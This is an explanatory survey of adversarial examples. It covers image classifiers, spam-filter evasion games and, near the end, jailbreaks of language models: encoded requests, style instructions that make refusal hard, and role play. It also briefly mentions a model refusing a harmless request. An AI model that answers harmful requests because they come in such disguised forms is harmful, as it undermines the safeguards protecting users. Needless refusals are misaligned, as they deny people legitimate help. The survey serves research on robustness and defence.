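# Adversarial examples in classifiers and language models

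## Classifiers, small changes and language models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model makes an error, although a person would judge the input unchanged in what matters. For example, changing the brightness of a photograph's pixels in a computed pattern, by amounts too small to see, can make a program that recognised a panda report a gibbon with near certainty. Researchers have also found such inputs for programs that transcribe speech, detect malware and sort mail. Spammers were altering messages to get past filters about a decade before anyone tried the technique on a deep neural network. More recently the idea has spread to language models, where the alteration might be an odd character, a mixture of languages, an irrelevant paragraph or an instruction with two possible readings, but how well the idea fits these models is an open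 question. Image classifiers are a better starting point because every part of the idea has an exact definition for them.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. For images, the input is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of photographs in ten classes (airplane, cat, truck and so on), has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. An image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so a change of one in the stored value becomes a change of 1/255. In this report, x is the whole list of numbers and p(c | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

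The model computes those probabilities from the input using a set of parameters, or weights, often many millions of them. Training is the process of finding good values for these weights. It uses a measure of how wrong the model is on a given image, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, which is near zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if one number increased slightly and all the others stayed the same. In training, these numbers are the weights, and the program repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, across many images.

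The same calculation also works with the weights fixed and the image allowed to vary. The gradient then has 3,072 entries, one for each brightness value in the image, and the sign of each entry shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the model's error. Many methods of making adversarial images use this gradient.

### The definition, and how to measure a small change

Let x be an image whose correct class is c\*, and let δ be a change to it, one number for each brightness value. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the standard definition as two conditions:

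argmax p(c | x + δ) ≠ c\*  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The left-hand condition requires the most probable class for the altered image to be wrong, and the right-hand condition limits the size of the change to ε, the perturbation budget.

Two common measures of the size of a change are the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They can rank changes quite differently. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual L-infinity limit for that dataset, gives an L2 size of about 1.74. Changing one value from 0 (fully dark) to 1 (fully bright) gives a size of 1 by both norms, which is smaller in L2 but about thirty times the L-infinity limit. Neither norm measures how different two images look to a person. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can be a large change by both norms, even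 though the photograph looks the same. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the state of the field, therefore treats resistance to such bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since a model that resists every change within the limit may still be fooled by one outside it.

An attack is targeted if the attacker wants the classifier to output a particular wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, and a test's threat model specifies all three. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's parameters and so compute the gradient exactly. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs, or build the altered input against another model and hope that it transfers to the target.

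Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every change the budget allows. No one can measure robust accuracy directly, because there are too many permitted changes to test. Under a budget of 8/255, each stored brightness value can take up to 17 levels, so the number of permitted versions of a single CIFAR-10 image has nearly 3,800 digits. Testers instead run a set of strong methods that search for a change that fools the model, and count an image as safe if all of them fail. Every published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better search could lower. The two scores can differ widely. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0%.

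### Why a worst-case change is unlike noise

It seems odd that changes this slight should matter at all, and a toy case shows how they can. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and chooses one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Give it 3,072 inputs, weights with a mean absolute size of 0.01, and an attacker who may move each input by 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. All the small contributions now push the same way, and the score rises by

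3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Now move every input by the same 8/255, but toss a coin for the direction. Most of the contributions cancel. What remains has a typical size (a standard deviation, strictly) of

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017,

if the weights are all of equal size; uneven weights raise the figure somewhat. Both changes use the full budget on every input, and to the eye they would look like the same faint grain. Their effects differ by a factor of about 55, the square root of the number of inputs.

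If the score is a log-odds, as in logistic regression, a model that gives the right class a 60% probability has a score of about 0.41. The coin-toss change will typically leave that probability between 59.6% and 60.4%. The aligned change, made in the direction that lowers the score, reduces the probability to about 36%, so the model picks the wrong class.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) generalizes the argument. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the aligned change moves the score by ε × m × n. This shift grows with the number of inputs, while the L-infinity size of the change stays the same. A change of the same visible strength can therefore move the score further in a larger image, unless the weights shrink to compensate.

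The sum above proves nothing about deep networks, which are not linear, but the gap between worst-case and random changes carries over to them at least in part. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) derives bounds showing that nonlinear classifiers also withstand random noise well if the boundary between their classes does not curve too sharply. Adding random noise to inputs may therefore be a poor way to test or harden a model against adversarial changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits using images with random noise as strong as their adversarial changes. It still misread 86.2% of their adversarial images, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary network.

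### The first findings in deep networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image and a wrong label, they searched for the change with the smallest L2 size that would make the network give that label, while keeping every brightness value within its legal range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. This worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. Their best-known pictures come from AlexNet, whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest had started the boom in deep learning. They made near-identical copies of a random selection of photographs that AlexNet had recognised correctly, and it labelled all the copies "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less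 than two of the 255 brightness steps.

They also compared their changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

They were most surprised that altered images made for one network also fooled networks trained on different data. They split 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each, so that the networks shared no examples. Altered images made for a network from one half, scaled up to a distortion of 0.1, produced an error rate of 43% in a network from the other, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength. At the original, smaller distortion, the transfer was much weaker, 5.9% against 2.4% for noise, so the effect depends a good deal on the size of the distortion.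 Even so, it is hard to attribute mistakes shared by two networks to the quirks of one.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in improbable pockets scattered densely through the space of images, as the rational numbers are among the reals. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues, now including Szegedy, disagreed. They argued that the cause was the same as in the toy case: networks respond to their inputs almost linearly, so the harmful changes form broad regions that can be reached by changing an input in the right direction. The earlier paper already contained some evidence for this. Depth was evidently not the cause, because a plain linear classifier of digits needed an average distortion of 0.062 before it got everything wrong, close to the 0.058 and 0.065 that two deeper networks needed.

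If the linear view is right, a search is unnecessary. One step should do, and the paper gives the step, known as the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label, and ∇ₓ J the gradient with respect to the image. The formula keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every brightness value by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is the untargeted form. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also gives the targeted form, which replaces y with the wanted label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss for that label falls.

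"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" demonstrates the attack on a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Adding the sign pattern at a strength of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, changed the label to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the pattern alone "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence. The digit-reading network that misread 89.4% of the altered images also had high confidence in its wrong answers, averaging 97.6%. In that test, pixels could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range, but people can still read the digits easily because they are practically black and white.

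The results from one control fit the linear account well. A type of network that responds only near particular points, and so behaves very differently from a linear model, still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. It also learned too poorly to be of much use. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity does not explain every mistake, or every mistake that different networks share, and researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples.

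### From pixels to tokens

Many language models now accept images as well as text, and the account above applies to those images too. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) altered the images in a set of visual questions by taking repeated small gradient steps. This reduced the accuracy of both models they tested, Llama 3.2 Vision and LLaVA. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on the unaltered images, but its accuracy fell less.

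A language model is, in a narrow sense, a classifier. It takes the text so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token, adds one of the likely tokens to the text and repeats the process. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character, and *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Each token has an identifying number, which stands for a long vector. The network works on these vectors rather than on letters, which is why, until recently, language models could not count the r's in "strawberry".

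The vocabulary comes from byte-pair encoding. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm, which cuts a large body of text into bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair, makes that pair a new token, and repeats. New text goes through the same merges in the same order, so a given string always yields the same tokens, even though the vocabulary allows many other ways to split it. Zheng and colleagues gave models these other splits, which had not appeared in their training. Across 20 benchmarks, the most robust of three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, kept 93.4% of its performance on randomly chosen splits and 90.8% when the text was split into single characters. The least robust, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, kept 73.1% and 62.0%. The unfamiliar token sequences reduced accuracy, but the models still kept most of their performance, and those with higher scores on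 the standard tokens lost less.

Someone typing text cannot directly choose how it is split into tokens, but changing the characters has a similar effect. Replacing a Latin letter with a homoglyph, a character that looks like it but has a different computer code, changes the tokens while the word looks the same on the screen. This is about as close as text comes to the invisible change in a photograph.

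Adversarial attacks on text and images differ mathematically because tokens are discrete. An attacker can make a pixel 1/255 brighter, but can't move a token 1/255 of the way from "cat" to "dog". The attacker can still compute a gradient for the vectors that represent the tokens, but a step along it usually ends at a point that corresponds to no token. Rando and colleagues judge searches over text to be so inefficient that they are close to random guessing. They also report that people still found worse failures by hand than automated methods did, the reverse of what had happened with images. With text, failing to find an adversarial example is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than it is with images.

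### Two failures to keep apart

After its first training, a language model simply continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it to follow instructions. This later training includes safety training, which teaches the model, among other things, which requests to refuse. For years safety training mostly taught refusal, according to the related-work survey in *ALTSTEER* (2026). Its aim has since widened. The OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method, used for GPT-5, that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards helpfulness within safety limits, so the model can answer the harmless part of a doubtful request and leave out the rest.

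Unusual input can therefore cause a language model to fail in two ways. The model may give a wrong answer to an ordinary task, such as a sum, a translation or a question about a document, or it may answer a request that it should have refused. The first kind of failure resembles the misclassified panda, because the right answer stays the same after the alteration but the model no longer gives it. Clean and robust accuracy apply to these tasks in much the same way as to classifiers, provided that someone can say which alterations leave the task unchanged.

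The failure to refuse fits the definition badly. A perturbation budget makes sense for images because the right answer depends on the starting image. If the change turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, "dog" becomes the right answer. Rando and colleagues point out that a harmful answer is unwelcome whatever input produced it. There is therefore no original input to stay close to and no natural limit on the change. Reducing one failure can also increase the other. A model has to understand a disguised request to answer it harmfully, so a disguise that garbles the text past understanding makes the model a worse reader but safer in that instance. A single score for "robustness to strange text" would not distinguish the two failures.

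The usual measure for failures to refuse is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the error the tester was looking for. A program can check an attack on an image classifier by comparing two labels, but a language model's output has to be judged, and the rate depends on the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight commonly used automated evaluators on identical outputs. For the same 520 answers from one model, Llama-3, the success rate was 1.9% according to one evaluator, 7.7% according to another and 5.0% according to the one person who labelled them. Part of the spread was error, since the evaluator with the highest rate had flagged refusals that merely mentioned bombs. Part came from different definitions of success. The simplest evaluator searches for phrases of refusal and counts any answer without one as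 a success, so it would count an obvious joke written in response to a request for fake news.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is meaningful only once the tester has specified what counts as success, which requests are included and under what conditions the attacker works. If each request has a one in twenty chance of getting through, a tester who tries once per request will report about 5%. With the same model and attack, a tester who tries each request fifty times and keeps the best result will report about 92%, provided the tries are independent.

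### Four views

Explanations of these failures fall into four groups, two about classifiers and two about language models. One view is that classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right label but that a small change can reverse. A rival view is that the fault lies in the network itself, for instance in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one slightly disturbs others. For language models, one view is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the training that gave the model its abilities, so the model can understand a request in an unusual form and still fail to refuse it. The other is that the model is worse at reading unusual text because its training included little of it, and that its mistakes there are ordinary lapses of competence.

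## Two views of why classifiers fail

Non-robust features and superposition both explain classifier errors by what a network learns. Security researchers have an older approach to the same errors. They consider a sender who wants to get something past a filter and the filter's owner, who wants to stop it, and ask how much effort or money each move takes and who would have reason to make it.

### Features that people do not use

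Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use any pattern that improves it, whether or not a person would notice. Such training does not favor ears and a tail over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well. If photographs contain many such patterns, an accurate network will come to rely on them, and an attacker can reverse them with a change too small to see. On this view, the network has learned patterns that really do predict the label, though people don't use them.

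The paper makes this exact for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. Write E for the average over the data. A feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

which means that its value tends to agree in sign with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every input:

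E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

A made-up example shows why a classifier would rely on a measurement that an attacker can easily reverse. Suppose two measurements, with independent errors, help to separate two equally common classes. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. The second is fainter but more reliable. After rescaling, its average agreement with the label is 0.89, compared with 0.71 for the first. If an attacker moves either measurement by 0.2 toward the wrong class, the first's agreement falls to 0.57, while the second's falls to −0.89, so the second now strongly indicates the wrong class.

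The best classifier for unaltered inputs gives the faint measurement forty times the weight of the other. It is right 98.7% of the time on those inputs, but only 9% of the time against an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.2. A classifier that ignores the faint measurement scores 84.1% on unaltered inputs and 78.8% under attack. It is more robust, but it loses almost 15 points of accuracy on unaltered inputs because it discards useful information. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this problem and show that adversarial training makes the classifier less sensitive to useful directions like the faint measurement as the budget grows. The trade-off is not universal, since they also describe data on which some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training fails to find it.

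### Learning from the wrong labels

Whether real photographs contain such features is a question for experiment. Ilyas and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and on a restricted version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, say a dog, they picked a target class, say "cat".
3. They altered the image very slightly, so that the network classified it as a cat.
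4. They labelled the altered image "cat". To a person it was still a photograph of a dog, now with the wrong label.
5. They trained a new network, in the ordinary way, on nothing but these altered and relabelled images.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the targets at random, and in the other they gave each original class a fixed target, so that every dog, for instance, became a "cat".

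| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on ordinary restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the alterations carried no information useful beyond the first network, the new network would have learned nothing from the random targets and scored about 10% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but it scored 63.3%. The fixed targets give a lower figure but arguably better evidence. In that version, every image of a given class gets the same wrong label, so the visible content predicts the label perfectly. A network that learned this rule, for example by labelling anything that looks like a dog "cat", would get almost every ordinary test image wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned the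 faint patterns even though an easy visible rule was available.

The alterations therefore contained real evidence about the target class, and the same evidence occurs in unaltered photographs. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer, as they did between the digit-reading networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate data. Two networks trained on the same kind of photograph will tend to learn the same faint patterns, so a change that reverses those patterns will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five network designs on altered images made for a sixth network, a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

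They also ran the reverse experiment, trying to keep only the robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both images in much the same way. A new network trained on the adjusted images, without adversarial training, was accurate on ordinary test images and kept a good deal of that accuracy under attack. When they used an ordinary network to build the images, the new network was accurate on ordinary test images but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability thus depends partly on the training data, so changing the data can reduce it, as can better training methods.

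Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". Nothing in the data marks ears as a proper reason for labeling an image "cat" and a faint texture as an improper one. People make that distinction, and a network will follow it only if its developers build the preference into training. The researchers also conclude that if a network relies on patterns that people can't perceive, an explanation that makes sense to people will leave out part of what the network does.

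### Replies

Preetum Nakkiran replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) by constructing adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features. They do not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. Some adversarial examples are therefore faults of one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable unless its training discourages their use. They also say Nakkiran's result supports their theory, which predicts that changes carrying no real evidence should not transfer or help a new network learn to classify ordinary images. Their concession still limits the theory, because a network without any non-robust features might have adversarial examples of another kind.

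Gabriel Goh raised two technical objections. The first is that the alterations may have added a little visible evidence for the target class, so that the new network learned partly from ordinary features. He estimated this leakage for the random targets and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy. It can hardly account for the result with fixed targets, where learning from the visible evidence would lead to wrong predictions. The second is that the definition also covers a feature made by mixing a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues answer that a network relying on such mixtures could not have passed their test, but they grant that their definition is broader than the idea it was meant to capture.

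A philosophical reply, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), accepts that the features are predictive and cannot be dismissed as overfitting, and calls for a theory of such "artifacts". It also reports evidence against the view that these patterns mean nothing to people. When human subjects guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image, they did well above chance on most images.

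In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) built the distinction between robust and non-robust features into toy data. Each input had 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and a small network had to reconstruct all 100 from 20 internal values. After adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings tested. At two of those settings, an ordinary network kept all 100. The result fits the theory and suggests that non-robust features and superposition may be connected. But the toy network does not classify anything. Elimadi also made the weak features about thirty times fainter than the strong ones, so it is not very surprising that an attack of fixed size ruined them first.

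### Spam as a contest

Spam filters raise the same problem with a real opponent. A Bayesian filter, the standard type in the early 2000s, counts how often each word has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Each word in a new message raises or lowers the message's total score, as in the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs. A spammer who can't remove the sales pitch can try to outweigh it by adding innocent words. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham argued that this would fail because the most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and the vocabulary of their work. Those words differ for every recipient, and the spammer doesn't know them.

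The programmer John Graham-Cumming tested the idea and presented his results at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. Only 0.04% of the messages altered with random words got through. A second attack succeeded by using feedback on which messages had arrived to find words that one user's filter trusted. However, it took 10,000 messages to that user, and blocking remote images cut off the feedback. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed this and later work and added another attack of his own, which floods a filter's training data with junk words. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered, or about 3,400 for each one. He judged attacks of this kind real "but either impractical or defeatable". The filter had exploitable errors throughout, but the effort needed to exploit them protected it.

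In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues turned this reasoning into a game. The sender gains points for each spam message that gets through and loses points for each change made to a message. The filter gains 1 point for each correct decision and loses 1 for each spam message it lets in. For each legitimate message it blocks, it loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the version of the game. The sender looks for the changes that will get a message through with the smallest loss of points, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain.

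In one version, a delivered message is worth 20 units to the sender and each added word costs 1. Suppose a message scores 4.5 points above the spam threshold, and the best innocent words available lower the score by 0.5 each. The sender can get the message through by adding nine words, for a net gain of 11 units. Now suppose the owner retrains the filter so that the best words lower the score by only 0.2 each. The sender would need 23 words, which cost more than the message is worth. An adversarial example still exists, but a rational sender has no reason to make it.

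A filter can also anticipate the sender's reasoning. Dalvi and colleagues designed one that works out, for each incoming message, which spam messages a rational sender might have disguised in this way, and raises its estimate that the message is spam accordingly. They tested it on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list, with a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before any disguise and all 481 once the sender could add words. The new filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the sender swapped words for synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

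These results assume that each side knows the other's costs, and that the spammer knows the filter's parameters but doesn't suspect that it was designed to anticipate evasion. When the two sides kept taking turns, their strategies never settled. Words that spammers used heavily stopped looking innocent, so spammers dropped them, and the words began to look innocent again.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the sender can see inside the filter. Their sender submits test messages and learns only whether each one passes. The sender doesn't try to reconstruct the whole filter, only to find a message that passes and is as close as possible to the one that would sell best. They proved that, for linear filters that record only whether each word is present, and with all changes counted equally, a sender can find a passing message that requires at most twice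 the minimum number of changes. The number of test messages needed grows only polynomially with the number of features. Keeping a filter's weights secret is therefore weak protection if the sender can test it freely, and restricting feedback matters more.

### Rules that fit an attacker

Lowd and Meek measured distance from the message the spammer most wanted to send. Image research after Szegedy and colleagues measured it from a random test-set photograph, and much of that research described the result as a security issue. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which attackers would face these constraints. They sorted attackers by what they could submit and looked for a real case of each type.

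| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that no one can detect | None that they found compelling |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match, cropped or reframed to escape detection |
| Anything that would not arouse suspicion | A television advert that gives hidden commands to a voice assistant |
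| Anything that carries a certain content or function | Spam, or malware that must still run |
| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

Viewers of the boxing match know the stream is pirated and will tolerate an ugly picture, so the pirate gains nothing from making an invisible change. An invisible change is also unnecessary for attacking a stop sign, a favourite example in this research. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind also knocks them down.

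Gilmer and colleagues also argue that defending against the wrong attacker can do harm. Many defences of the time lowered accuracy on unaltered images, which helps an attacker who just submits ordinary images until one is misclassified. Protection within a perturbation budget also did not extend far beyond it. The best defence then known for handwritten digits had withstood many attempts to break it within its L-infinity limit of 0.3, but its accuracy fell to zero when Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, leaving every digit easy to read. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle caused an error after a median of six tries.

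Goodfellow, a co-author, put a partial dissent into the paper. He thought that counting errors on ordinary test images misses what an attacker cares about, such as whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. The images that the fast gradient sign method produces are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible images, yet an attacker can hit one almost every time. He thought the right balance between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack depends on how often an attacker will be present. In the paper's example, one defence, tested against one attack, is worth the clean accuracy it loses only if at least 7.1% of inputs come from such attackers. The same calculation applies to the two invented measurements. Ignoring the faint one loses 14.6 points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains 69.8 under attack, so it raises overall accuracy only if attackers supply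 more than about 17% of the inputs.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. At a research seminar that summer, participants from companies had kept saying that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. The great majority of these pages were unlike anything in its training data, and in a small sample of the rest they found decades-old tricks. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge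 of phishing.

A deployed model is usually one part of a larger system, which also adds to the cost of an attack. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, and an attacker has to get past all of them. The first layers aim to stop attacks at scale, including those that depend on large numbers of queries. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's labour.

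The evidence that real attackers avoid gradients is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Incident databases may miss successful evasions because nobody noticed them. The phishing sample consisted of pages that left the detector unsure, so it would not include a page that had fooled the detector completely. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is incomplete, ending their conference slides with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, found that all six of the most-studied types of attack apply to systems in use, but that research is "often too generous with the attacker" about access to information. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) uses the argument that real attackers avoid gradients to question expensive defences for network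 intrusion detection systems. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of Gmail's malware detector, points out that attackers can also search methodically without gradients.

### Where the views part

Suppose that a network misreads a photograph after an invisible change that no one has any reason to make. For Ilyas and colleagues, the error is informative even if no one exploits it, because it shows that the network and its users rely on different evidence. Someone thinking like Dalvi and colleagues would leave the error alone, as they would the 23-word disguise, if fixing it would lose more than it gained. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Gilmer and colleagues write that such errors "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible", and they suggest presenting the work as a contribution to machine learning in general.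 They object to sacrificing ordinary accuracy for the repair and calling the result security. The theory of non-robust features helps explain why the repair so often reduces ordinary accuracy.

The two views also differ on whether the changes must be invisible. In the relabelling experiment, the altered dog must still look like a dog, because otherwise the new network might have learned from visible signs of a cat and the result would prove nothing. A spammer can make visible changes as long as the message still sells, and a paragraph of stray words at the bottom does little harm. A small perturbation budget can therefore be useful for finding out what a network relies on, even if it poorly describes what an attacker will do.

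Both views can be right about the same filter. The definition of a non-robust feature allows any set of permitted changes, including "add up to twenty words". An innocent word that a spammer can easily add is therefore a non-robust feature, because it predicts legitimate mail well only until spammers start adding it to their messages. Once they do, the word loses its value as evidence, and the filter's owner has a reason to retrain. The faint patterns in photographs of dogs, by contrast, continue to predict dogs, so ordinary training does not discourage a classifier from using them.

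## Two views of why language models fail on unusual input

A spam filter is trained for one task, but a language model goes through pretraining (its first training, on a vast body of text), instruction training and safety training. According to the coverage view, a language model fails on inputs that one of these stages did not cover. According to the growing-ability view, failures are mostly due to limited ability, and they will become rarer as models read better, reason longer and are used with separate filters.

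### Competing objectives

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why a model that refuses a harmful request may answer the same request in another form. One is that the model has competing objectives, which an attacker can exploit by wording a request so that the objectives of continuing the text plausibly and following instructions both favour an answer, while only safety favours a refusal.

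Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the formula used in training. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose method it carried over to GPT-4, to maximise a score of roughly this form:

(rating of the answer) − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text)

The rating reflects people's preferences, including their preference for safe answers. The other two terms keep the model close to what it had already learned, and β and γ set their weights. Training therefore balances safety against other goals, and the model can become less safe in exchange for doing better on those goals.

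A simplified case shows how this could happen. If the last term is left out and the reward for a refusal always exceeds the reward for a harmful answer by the same amount, the best solution multiplies the starting model's odds of refusing by the same factor on every request. Suppose that factor is 1,000. If the starting model was equally likely to refuse or answer, the trained model refuses 99.9% of the time. But if the wording of the request made the starting odds of a refusal 1 to 10,000, the trained model refuses only about 9% of the time.

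Wei and colleagues tested the idea on 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests when they were unmodified, 25% when an added style instruction made a refusal hard to word, and none when the researchers reversed that instruction. The effect therefore depended on the instruction's content, not just its presence.

### Mismatched generalisation

The other mechanism is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, including computer encodings, rare languages and odd formats. A model can therefore understand a harmful request written in one of these forms without having learned to refuse it.

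The clearest evidence in the paper comes from comparing a weaker and a stronger model. Wei and colleagues put the 32 requests into a standard computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a harmful answer to 3% of them, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not decode the request. GPT-4 could decode the requests and gave a harmful answer to 34%, which suggests that the weaker model was safer here only because it was worse at decoding.

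If this view is right, a more capable model will be easier to misuse unless its safety training keeps pace. Wei and colleagues expected later models to read ciphers that GPT-4 could not, which would give developers more forms of text to defend with each generation. By the same reasoning, broader safety training should close the gap, at least for the forms it covers. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model that had apparently learned to refuse harmful role play, resisted every role-play attack in the study. But it also refused a harmless request in the same style, and at least one other kind of attack succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests.

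Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call "safety-capability parity". For example, a filter cannot flag a request written in an encoding it cannot decode. More data does not resolve competing objectives, because the trade-off is part of the formula the model is trained to optimize. For this problem, Wei and colleagues suggest building human values into pretraining from the start.

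Recent papers still support this diagnosis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates both mechanisms, and Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, describe safeguards trained on English as brittle when languages mix. But the diagnosis is hard to test from outside. The companies do not publish their safety-training data, so Wei and colleagues had to infer what it left out. This risks circularity, because almost any successful attack can count as proof that safety training missed something. A fair test needs a measure of coverage that does not depend on whether the model failed.

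### Better readers, longer reasoning and filters

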